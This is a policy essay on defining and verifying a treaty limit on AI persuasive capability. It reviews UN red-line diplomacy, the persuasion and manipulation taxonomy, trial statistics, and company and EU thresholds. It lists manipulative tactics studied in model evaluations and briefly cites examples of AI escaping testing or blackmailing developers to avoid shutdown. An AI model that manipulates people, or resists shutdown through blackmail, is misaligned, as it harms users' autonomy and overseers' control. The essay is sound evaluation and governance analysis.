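# Defining and Verifying an International Limit on AI Persuasive Capability

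## What a treaty limit on AI persuasion would restrict

A treaty limit on AI persuasion would be an agreement among states that no AI model may exceed a stated power to change people's minds. A model is the trained system behind a chatbot or writing tool, and persuasion is any communication intended to change what a person believes or does. One clause might read, "No party shall allow the release of a model that, in a standard test, moves opinion on a political question more than 5 points further on a 100-point scale than a printed leaflet does." These details are illustrations, but a real clause would need to specify a test, a baseline for comparison and a threshold.

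A treaty limit on AI persuasion would be a capability limit, which is a rule about what a model can do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Interest in the idea has grown with the reach of conversational AI. In July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments that AI could sway elections and that it had reached a billion people in two years, while the internet took fifteen, according to an automatic transcript of the meeting (United Nations, *Setting the Scene*).

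### Red lines and the state of the diplomacy

An AI red line is a prohibition on an AI behaviour, use or capability that states agree never to breach. The current campaign for red lines began on 22 September 2025, when CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) at the UN General Assembly with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. More than 200 people signed, including ten Nobel laureates, former heads of state and some senior staff of AI companies. They asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

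The Call lists "large-scale manipulation of individuals including children" among its dangers, but the sample red lines that the organisers published alongside it do not include manipulation. They cover nuclear command, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, self-replication and systems that nobody can switch off. They also include a ban on AI that passes itself off as human, which is the closest they come to restricting persuasion. This ban only requires disclosure, so an openly artificial system would comply however persuasive it was. The organisers endorsed no particular red line and left the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

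Ideas much closer to a persuasion limit came up on 4 December 2025 at a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the rule of law held that year in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises the discussion among 76 experts from 16 countries. One idea was to prohibit deploying systems with "superhuman persuasion" abilities that rest on behavioural targeting or psychological profiling. Another was to bar from public release any system that can shift users' beliefs, or make users emotionally attached to it, on a scale that threatens the autonomy of a large proportion of them. These ideas drew notable support but not full consensus, and the summary gives no figure for "superhuman" or "large".

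The wording leaves two gaps. It restricts release, so a government could build such a system and keep it for its own information operations, which is presumably the case that other governments would worry about most. It also defines the forbidden capability in terms of profiling, so a model that became just as persuasive through plain argument might not be covered. The participants themselves saw no easy way to define "material" manipulation, or to prove that an AI system had caused a particular psychological harm. They broadly agreed that gradual harmonisation through existing laws and coalitions was more practical than waiting for an ambitious treaty.

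UN officials used the phrase "red lines" in 2026, but mostly for issues other than persuasion. Guterres warned in Geneva in July that "a machine-enabled lie can now persuade as effectively as the truth", but his red lines concerned human rights and the principle that humans must make high-stakes decisions in justice, healthcare and policing. In September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, also called for international red lines. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, reports that his examples of AI that is "too powerful" were a system that escapes its testing environment and one that blackmails its developers to avoid shutdown; they did not include persuasion.

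Guterres spoke in July at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to every UN member. Its co-chairs saw views beginning to converge in four areas, none of which was a limit on AI's persuasive power. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four as AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights with particular attention to children, and the need for cooperation.

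The most recent step came on 23 November 2026, when Guterres asked states at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that they start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). A day later, he told the Security Council that AI-driven falsehoods had undermined trust in political processes, and that parties who cannot agree on what is real cannot agree on peace. He also asked for common methods to evaluate and verify AI risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

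As of early December 2026, no public text in this line of diplomacy, from the Global Call to Bridgetown, contains a persuasion threshold, though an unpublished draft might. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, already a treaty, is based on compatibility with human rights rather than measured capability. The Global Call's deadline is less than four weeks away, and the next Global Dialogue will not meet until May 2027, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United States, home to several of the leading developers, has lately moved in another direction. In September, President Trump brought together technology executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Anyone drafting a persuasion limit would have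 little existing text to work from and would first need to decide what "persuasion" covers.

### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

A red line needs a definition precise enough for a tester to apply. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an opinion post on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends drawing one boundary around clearly acceptable conduct and another around clearly unacceptable conduct, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. The post uses a ban on "power-seeking" AI to show how hard this can be. One puzzle is whether responding persuasively to a prompt would count as power-seeking.

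The most developed definitions come from a taxonomy of AI persuasion that Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) restates the taxonomy and reports experiments based on it. The table gives the taxonomy's distinctions, with an invented AI financial adviser as the example.

| Term | How the influence works | What the adviser does |
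|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Any influence aimed at changing a belief or a behaviour | Argues for a risky fund |
| Rational persuasion | Open aims, relevant facts and sound reasons, which the person can weigh and reject | Shows the fund's gains and losses and explains why it suits this saver |
| Manipulation | Gets around or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias | Works on a nervous saver's fear of being the only one left behind |
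| Deception | Deliberately causes a false belief | Invents the fund's past returns |
| Coercion | Forcibly restricts the person's options | Locks the savings account until the saver invests |

Rational persuasion and manipulation are both kinds of persuasion, and deception is a kind of manipulation. Coercion is not persuasion, because it removes choices instead of influencing how someone chooses. A treaty that capped "persuasion" would therefore cover a good teacher as well as a con artist. One that covered only "deception" would miss an adviser who manipulates a saver by frightening them with only true statements.

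Akbulut and colleagues describe manipulation as deliberately circumventing a person's reasoning. This definition is hard to apply to language models because it is far from settled whether they do anything deliberately. In practice, the researchers avoid the question by counting observable tactics. A treaty would probably have to do the same, or else consider the intentions of the people who wrote the model's instructions.

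They also separate two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is the wrong of trying to subvert another person's ability to deliberate, so all manipulation involves it, even when the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for the person. The saver who resists the adviser's scare tactics suffers process harm but not outcome harm, and the same is arguably true of a saver who gives in and happens to make money.

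A law can restrict either. The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, which is mainly an outcome test. This test is hard to apply in a laboratory before a model's release, because no ethics board would let researchers inflict significant harm on volunteers. Akbulut and colleagues use small stakes as a substitute for significant harm.

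### Efficacy, propensity and use

A rule on AI persuasion could restrict any of three things, and much of the public discussion runs them together.

Efficacy is how far a model changes people's beliefs or behaviour compared with a control group. The invented clause at the start of this section is an efficacy limit. Such a limit addresses persuasive power directly, but it doesn't take into account how the model got its result. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because the score doesn't distinguish opinion changes caused by good arguments from those caused by manipulative tactics.

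Propensity is how often a model tries manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. Akbulut and colleagues measure it by looking for eight tactics in the model's replies:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning an out-group
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

A second AI model, which the team checked against human ratings, reads each reply. The score is the share of replies that use at least one of the tactics. A model can score badly without changing anyone's mind, so a propensity limit would restrict the tactics a model uses without limiting how persuasive it can be.

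The evidence so far suggests that counting manipulative tactics can't stand in for measuring changes in people's views, though it is far cheaper than recruiting thousands of participants. When the DeepMind team told Gemini 3 Pro to use manipulative tactics, 30.3% of its replies on public policy contained one, compared with 8.8% when the team gave it only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions changed participants' views on policy about equally often.

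A use rule restricts what people may do with a model but leaves the model's capabilities unrestricted. Examples are the EU's ban on subliminal manipulation and the Global Call's suggested ban on impersonating humans. Use rules can be enforced without a persuasion score, but someone has to catch the offender. That is a serious weakness in a treaty between states if the offender is a government running a covert influence campaign.

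Two prominent figures in the UN process illustrate the choice between use rules and a capability limit. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Geneva dialogue, described AI as a tool that could serve propaganda and coercion "in the bad hands". United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* pairs that remark with a comparison to cars, which need rules for whoever is driving. This reasoning supports use rules. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wants governments to "regulate the persuasion and manipulation machinery itself" and stop policing individual pieces of content, as quoted in The Sociable's *AI erodes information integrity, weakens shared reality required for public trust*. "Machinery" could mean the models or the platforms and recommendation systems around them, and her position points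 towards a capability limit only if it means the models.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Of the three, only an efficacy limit requires experiments on people. The usual design is a randomised trial, much like a drug trial. The DeepMind study is a good guide to the steps because it had 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and the team published its protocol.

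Participants first rated their view on a question from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned them to groups at random, which makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so that any later difference between them comes from the treatment or from chance. People in the treatment groups chatted with the model for at least five exchanges while it argued for one side. The control group read a set of cards that also argued for one side. Everyone then rated the question again and could sign a petition or give up part of a small bonus for the cause, which shows whether a change of opinion carries over into action. The charities and some other details were fictional, and the researchers told participants so at the end.

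The cards make this an active control, so the comparison measures only what the conversation adds to one-sided reading material. A passive control group would read nothing, or something irrelevant, and the comparison would measure the model's whole effect.

Suppose 1,000 people rate their support for a road toll on a 100-point scale. Half then talk to an AI model that favours the toll, and half read cards that favour it. The AI group's average rises from 40 to 52 and the card group's from 40 to 45, so the model's estimated effect is 12 − 5 = 7 points. Researchers often call these "percentage points", but an average shift of 7 does not mean that 7% of people changed sides. If the model were compared with a passive control group whose average did not change, its estimated effect would be 12 points.

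Another 1,000 people would give a slightly different answer. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. If individual changes of opinion in each group have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 25 points, the interval is 7 ± 1.96 × √(25²/500 + 25²/500), or from 3.9 to 10.1 points. With only 50 people in each group, it would run from −2.8 to 16.8, and the researchers could not rule out that the model was less persuasive than the cards. Even with the larger trial, an inspector would have some difficulty applying the 5-point limit imagined earlier, because the best estimate is above the limit but the interval includes values below it.

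Researchers also report results as odds ratios, which suit yes-or-no outcomes such as whether someone crosses from one side of the scale to the other. Suppose 300 people in each group began below 50, and 90 crossed to the other side after talking to the AI, compared with 60 after reading the cards. The odds of crossing are 90 to 210 (0.43) in the AI group and 60 to 240 (0.25) in the card group. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.7, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.2 to 2.5. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups.

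The odds ratio of 1.7 here corresponds to a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of people who switched, from 20% to 30%. That is 1.5 times as many people, not 1.7 times as many. On a question where only 2% of people would switch after reading the cards, the same ratio would mean a rise to about 3.4%. A treaty that stated its limit as an odds ratio would therefore allow very different amounts of mind-changing on different topics.

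### Three hard cases

A health ministry might set up a truthful chatbot that answers parents' questions about vaccines and changes many parents' minds. Its purpose is public, and parents can check its facts and disagree. Under the DeepMind definitions, this is rational persuasion, with no process harm and, if the vaccines are good for the children, no outcome harm. An efficacy limit would still prohibit the chatbot if it scored high enough, while a use rule against covert or deceptive campaigns would not restrict it.

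A propensity limit should not restrict it either, but that depends on the scoring. A judge looking for appeals to fear might well mark down an accurate account of what measles can do to a baby, because it is frightening. A chatbot that chose only the facts that favour its side and hid its aim would lack the open goals that rational persuasion requires, even if everything it said were true. The milder of the two AI versions in the DeepMind study was close to this, because the researchers gave it a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

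The second case is an app that manipulates people ineffectively but reaches a billion of them. A companion app might use guilt and false urgency to promote a political cause, yet raise the share of users who switch sides only from 20% to 20.1%. Across a billion users, that increase is a million people. The process harm is vast because the app tried to subvert every user's judgment. A propensity test would expose the app quickly because the tactics appear in the transcripts.

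The model would pass an efficacy test. To have the conventional 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, researchers would need around 2.5 million people in each group. More fundamentally, these experiments measure the average effect per person, while the danger here comes from multiplying a tiny effect by an enormous audience. That audience belongs to the app's owner and is not a capability of the model. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to a society, and that studies of one person talking to one model only partly address this. A treaty meant for this case would have to restrict reach or conduct.

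The hardest of the three is a fundraising model whose honest appeals bring in more money than any human fundraiser could. It describes real needs, says that it is an AI and names the charity it works for. Donors end up with less money, but giving to a cause they have come to care about is not obviously against their interests, so outcome harm is hard to establish. Whether there is process harm depends on when an honest emotional appeal becomes pressure. A true story about a hungry child can make people feel guilty, and inducing guilt is on the list of manipulative tactics.

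People who object only to manipulation have little reason to restrict this model, but those who fear persuasive power itself have more reason, since whoever controls the fundraiser can move more money than any rival, honestly or not. It is not quite clear whether the Athens Roundtable wording would cover the model. It is superhuman in the ordinary sense, but it might use no psychological profiling, and it lacks the secret loyalty to its provider that participants singled out as a mark of unacceptable persuasion.

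The best argument for including it in a limit is that a skill at finding the words that move a particular donor may carry over to other causes. Another operator with access to the same model could use it for a sham charity or a hostile government. A use rule would apply only after someone had done that, and a propensity test of the honest version might show nothing in advance.

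## Persuasion thresholds that companies, researchers and regulators have written

Treaty drafters could draw on earlier attempts by companies, a researcher and the European Union to describe when AI persuasion becomes dangerous. The companies' attempts appear in frontier safety frameworks, documents in which a developer names the capabilities that worry it and says what it will do when a model reaches them.

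Nobody wrote these texts for a treaty. A company can use its own judgement and rewrite a threshold that stops making sense, but states that distrust each other need a rule that two testers would apply in the same way. The rule has to specify which outcome counts, which people take part in the test, and who decides that a model has crossed the threshold. It also has to specify the comparator (the leaflet, person or earlier model against which testers measure the effect) and the elicitation (the prompting, tools and extra training that bring out the most a model can do).

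### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) made persuasion one of four risks that the company would track, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI defined a model's persuasive capability by the quality of human persuasion that the model could produce at almost no cost. It worried that a model could produce strong persuasion, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, without the considerable human effort this usually takes.

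| Level | What the model's content can match | OpenAI's reasoning | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are everywhere and have little effect | Release allowed |
| Medium | Typical human content, such as an op-ed in a reputable outlet or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Like hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce | Release allowed |
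| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections | Development allowed, but no release |
| Critical | Strong enough to make "almost anyone" act on a belief against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets | No further development |

The consequences of reaching OpenAI's threshold made it close to a real capability limit, but they depended on the model's score after OpenAI had added safeguards. A model with enormous persuasive power could pass if it reliably refused to use that power. That may be reasonable for a company that keeps control of its models, but a government that holds a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make the model work) can train the refusals away. A treaty would therefore need to use the score before safeguards.

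The comparators are the weakest part of the scheme as treaty language. The medium level has two, which may not be equally persuasive. If an op-ed moves opinion by 3 points and a conversation moves it by 8, a model that moves it by 5 exceeds one comparator but not the other. "Country-wide change agent" is a worse comparator because OpenAI did not define it. It presumably means someone like the leader of a national movement, whose influence comes from fame, organisation and years of repetition. Researchers cannot reproduce these in a trial's control group, although OpenAI asked for effectiveness that was "empirically comparable".

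The gap between medium and high is also very large. A model as persuasive as the best advertising agency would be more persuasive than a typical individual but much less persuasive than a national leader. It would presumably count as medium, so OpenAI could release it.

The statistical part of testing the critical level would take only a few hundred people. Suppose "almost anyone" means 99% of people. If 299 randomly chosen people all did what the model urged, testers could be 95% confident that it works on at least 99% of the population. If one person refused, they would need 473 people in total, with no other refusals. The rest of the definition is harder to test. Someone would have to decide what each volunteer's "natural interest" is, and research ethics would again limit the test to small stakes. A small-stakes test would measure something else, since many people might give up a small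 bonus just to be agreeable.

OpenAI was most demanding about elicitation, promising to test the "worst known case" by using tailored prompts and by giving versions of the model extra training for the misuse in question. A treaty would need the same tests, because a hostile operator would use both methods. The persuasion levels do not specify a country, language or type of audience. OpenAI's leadership and board were responsible for decisions, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group.

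OpenAI called the thresholds "speculative". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the framework but found it vague and thought the critical thresholds were too high. He also noted that it relied on people following its spirit and not gaming the metrics. A company might manage that with its own rules, but rival states could hardly count on each other to do so.

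### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

The levels lasted sixteen months. On 15 April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced them with a shorter list of tracked capabilities: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be on the list, a risk now had to meet five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
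- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could be death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could have produced the outcome with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

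OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" without saying which criteria they failed. It also argued that many of the problems need solving "at a systemic or societal level", and pointed to its work on technical standards and state laws for tracing where content comes from. OpenAI in effect replaced a capability limit with rules on use. In place of the levels, its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), listed restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave.

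The severity criterion probably does not explain the change by itself, because the threshold was nearly the same in 2023. At that time, OpenAI defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to "many individuals", and it tracked persuasion under that definition. Whether persuasion fails the "net new" criterion is also debatable. Propaganda is old, but the criterion takes cost and scale into account, and near-zero cost was OpenAI's original reason for concern.

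The difficulty of measuring harm and the slow pace of opinion change look like better explanations. A trial can show that a model moves opinion by 7 points, but it is far from clear how many points correspond to a thousand deaths. Opinion tends to change slowly enough for opponents to respond, though a stolen election or a war started on a lie may be hard to undo. A treaty that justified its limit by catastrophic harm would also lack a clear link between a test score and that harm.

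Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the company's argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that much of the problem needs a response from society, but did not think this excused OpenAI, and he quoted the old critical level in reply. His reply is a good one for the extreme case, because a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests would be a route to severe harm on most definitions, and might also be able to talk people out of the societal response.

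Mowshowitz also objected that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a "research category", a tier it had just created for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but did not yet meet the criteria. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological risks in this tier. Because the tier is for capabilities that don't yet meet the criteria, failing to meet them can't be why OpenAI left persuasion out. OpenAI may have had another reason, but it did not give one in the framework.

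Goldman and Kahn (2025) wrote in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. This slightly overstates what OpenAI wrote, since OpenAI promised to keep studying persuasion and investigating influence operations. But it dropped its commitment to grade each model's persuasive power and hold back any that scored too high. That choice is defensible if the harm comes mainly from who uses a model and how many people they reach. It does not help against a government that has its own model and so doesn't need to accept OpenAI's terms of use.

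New laws have since led OpenAI to include manipulation in its documents again. In May 2026, it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a separate document that explains how it complies with rules such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four "systemic" risks and defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including through influence operations and election interference.

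The document sets out three tiers of capability for each of the other risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It covers manipulation in only a paragraph, which refers to "this risk tier" without describing one. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing models beforehand.

OpenAI still bases its handling of the most serious risks on the Preparedness Framework. In August 2026, after a security incident and signs that its forthcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company promised to revise the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out plans for monitoring, alignment and security, but none for persuasion. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement as the current framework.

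### Google DeepMind's harmful manipulation level

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own framework as a Critical Capability Level. The company uses this term for a capability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless mitigated. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), published in April, still includes the level.

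A model reaches the level if its manipulative capabilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" as people interact with it. The change must also be reasonably likely to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale".

This wording connects persuasion to damage, which OpenAI's lower levels did not do, but it leaves testers with a lot to decide. It refers to changes in beliefs and behaviour, so a model that changed what people thought of a candidate but not how they voted might not qualify. The framework does not list the "identified" contexts or specify how large a "substantial" change is.

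It does define "additional" harm as harm beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline would suit a treaty because it would capture the total increase in persuasiveness, even if each model were only slightly more persuasive than the last. But it will become harder to use, because after years of chatbots, testers may struggle to say what people would believe, or what a propagandist could achieve, if chatbots did not exist.

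"Expected harm" is the bigger obstacle. It means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, and both depend on things outside the model, such as who operates it, how many people it reaches and whether a free press exposes the campaign. Two inspectors could agree that a model moves opinion by 10 points and still disagree about whether it has reached the level, because one is more confident that the press would expose the campaign. A treaty would probably have to fix these assumptions in advance or leave harm out of the test.

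Google DeepMind labels the level "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially as research develops. It recommends "Security level 2+" for models that reach the level. This is the second level of a scale for protecting model weights devised by RAND, a research organisation, plus defences against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The company argues that security measures that would seriously hold back innovation are not justified, because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and societies can defend themselves.

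The framework recommends the same security level for models that could be used to manipulate people as for those that could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. But that level is designed with non-state attackers in mind and may not keep out a foreign intelligence service, so a government that had promised not to build a highly persuasive model might be able to steal one.

Google can still release a model that reaches the level once it judges that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. One factor it may consider is whether other public models are equally capable and less protected. The requirement for safeguards against misuse applies only to external release, so the company can keep developing the model and using it internally. A treaty with the same rule would have the same gap as the Athens Roundtable wording, which restricted release but not possession.

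Google's framework also sets an alert threshold below the level, a test result that warns that a model may soon reach the level. If a model reaches the alert threshold but the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the level is still distant, its response may include moving the alert threshold. Google's own governance bodies make all of these decisions. This makes sense for a developer that is still learning what its tests mean, but a treaty could not let a party move the threshold alone, or the limit would rise whenever a model approached it.

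### What the Gemini 3 Pro test found

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) was the first publication to use the level. Its method resembles the larger experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, which Google DeepMind (2026) describes as part of the groundwork for its safety tests.

The company recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot and 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. The researchers again measured changes in opinion, donations and petition signatures. They told the model to persuade users of a set position and gave it manipulative tactics that it could choose to use.

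Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both did significantly better than the flashcards on most measures. The two models did not differ significantly from each other, and their results did not come near the alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than the older model, whether or not it was instructed to persuade, but the researchers saw no sign that this made it more effective. They based their conclusion mainly on efficacy.

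The report's manipulation section gives no number for the alert threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says the newer model's highest odds ratio for belief change, compared with a non-AI baseline, was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the alert threshold. If the company expresses the threshold as an odds ratio, which neither document confirms, it must be higher than 3.6. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, complained that the card only summarised the framework tests without giving details. A treaty would need to publish the threshold, since other states could not otherwise check that a model had passed.

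An odds ratio of 3.6 is substantial. If 20% of flashcard readers changed sides, about 47% of chatbot users would have done so. However, 3.6 is the highest of several noisy estimates, and the highest tends to be an overestimate.

In a trial with 421 chatbot users and 189 flashcard readers, shares of 47% and 20% would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.4 to 5.4. If the alert threshold were 5, the best estimate would be well below it, but the interval would be too wide to rule out that the model had crossed it.

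The finding of no significant gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro also does not rule out a real gain. If 47% of people changed sides after talking to the older model, the newer one would have to persuade about 57% for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even with 421 people talking to each model. A treaty that prohibited only "significant" gains over the previous model would therefore give developers a reason to run small trials. A developer could then make each model more persuasive than the last and still pass every time.

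The report describes elicitation only through instructions to the model. It mentions no post-training (further training of an already trained model) for persuasion, which OpenAI had promised in 2023 to include in its worst-case tests. The participants were paid volunteers in Britain, who may not respond like voters in Brazil or pensioners who believe they are talking to their bank.

Outside testers chosen by Google also gave Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful replies. This is useful evidence of what the model will write, but it does not show how persuasive the writing would be.

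### Counting people persuaded per dollar

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in December 2024, Holden Karnofsky uses "tripwire" to mean a capability that should trigger strong safeguards when a model reaches it. His tripwire for persuasion is a dramatic increase in the cost-effectiveness of professional persuasion. The measure could be the number of people who switch from one specified view to another in a randomised trial, divided by the money spent.

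Karnofsky's measure turns OpenAI's 2023 point about cheapness into something testers can calculate. Suppose a human canvasser costs $5 per conversation and changes the minds of 5 people in 100. Each changed mind costs $100. An AI model changes only 3 in 100, but each conversation costs 10 cents, so each changed mind costs about $3.33. The model is less persuasive per conversation but about 30 times more cost-effective. It would pass an efficacy limit set at the level of a human canvasser, but Karnofsky's measure would flag it.

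The measure also handles the companion app better than an efficacy limit does. The app raises the share of users who switch sides from 20% to 20.1%, or one extra person in every thousand. If each conversation costs a tenth of a cent, each extra switch costs $1. This shows why the app matters, but the effect would not be much easier to detect, because testers would still need an enormous trial to establish it.

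Its weakness as a treaty limit is that the result depends heavily on which costs are counted. The conversations themselves are cheap, but recruiting strangers for them may not be. If the AI campaign spends $2 on advertising to bring in each person, its cost per changed mind rises to $70, and its cost advantage over the canvasser falls from 30 times to 1.4 times, assuming the canvasser's $5 already includes finding people. A social media company that already has the audience would get a very different result from a newcomer using the same model.

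Prices also change, so a model that complied at release could breach the limit a year later, unaltered, because computing had become cheaper. A government could hide part of the cost by subsidising its data centres. Negotiators would need to agree on a standard price list, with fixed charges for computing and for reaching people, and on how often to update it. They would also need to define "dramatic" numerically.

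Governments arguably fear a low cost per changed mind more than high average persuasiveness. A foreign influence campaign that can afford a thousand times as many conversations as a good canvasser doesn't need to be more persuasive in each one.

### European law and the companies' answers to it

The European Union has binding rules on manipulation, but they set no numerical threshold. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, whose prohibitions have applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A companion provision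 covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

Article 5 in effect compares a person's decision with what the same person would have decided without the manipulation, which experiments can't observe. Suppose 20% of people switch sides after reading a leaflet and 30% after talking to a manipulative chatbot. A trial can show that the chatbot added 10 percentage points, but it can't identify which of the people who switched would not have done so with only the leaflet. A court can reach a view by reading one person's messages and hearing witnesses, but an inspector who has a model and no victims lacks comparable evidence.

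The law also regulates how people supply and use AI systems, rather than what a model could do under the strongest elicitation, and authorities and courts apply it. The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A treaty that copied Article 5 together with this exclusion would leave out the covert state campaigns that make an international limit seem necessary.

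The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to a capability approach. It names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess if they sign its safety chapter. The Code describes the risk as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, when it is aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. This description identifies the victims more clearly than either company framework does. It would cover a model that was very good at influencing finance ministers but useless on the general public, even though a trial on ordinary volunteers would miss that ability. However, the description contains no threshold, and developers have a lot of freedom in how they test for the risk.

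OpenAI, Google and xAI have all signed the safety chapter, but they describe the risk differently. OpenAI's definition begins with distorted behaviour. Google's level requires changes in both beliefs and behaviour. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) addresses models that are "superhuman at manipulating the beliefs of humans". A model that changed people's beliefs but not their behaviour could therefore fit xAI's description, fall short of Google's level and be a borderline case for OpenAI.

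The tests differ even more. OpenAI prefers to monitor its models after release, while Google runs trials with people. xAI uses MakeMeSay, a game devised by OpenAI in which one AI model has 15 turns to get another to say a codeword. The first model can't use the word itself, and it loses if the other model guesses it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini, one of xAI's smaller models, compared with 13% for the older Grok 4. xAI concluded that Grok 4.20 does not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion, because it did poorly on what the company calls a particularly simple test.

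MakeMeSay would suit a treaty body because it is cheap, any laboratory can repeat it, and it needs no ethics board. But a model that is bad at steering another model towards a codeword could still be good at frightening a pensioner. The newer model's lower score is also a little odd, given that xAI describes it as having advanced reasoning. The model may be less manipulative, or xAI may not have brought out its full ability. The card includes no human score for comparison and no limit on the acceptable number of wins.

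## Whether AI already persuades better than people do

A human expert looks like a more practical comparator than a "country-wide change agent", because testers can hire one. A treaty could prohibit any model that changes minds more than skilled human persuaders do in the same test. Not long ago, that would have left developers some room. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven studies from 2023 to 2025 and put AI and human persuaders about level on average, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*

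AI has since moved ahead in text conversation. The main evidence is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), which reports four experiments by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and two other universities. The researchers collected 18,978 conversations in which either an AI model or a person tried to persuade one of 6,923 participants.

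### The contest with human experts

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation. Software randomly matched each participant with an AI model or a human persuader who was online at that moment, without telling them which. A typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, so the scores measure the whole effect of a persuasive conversation.

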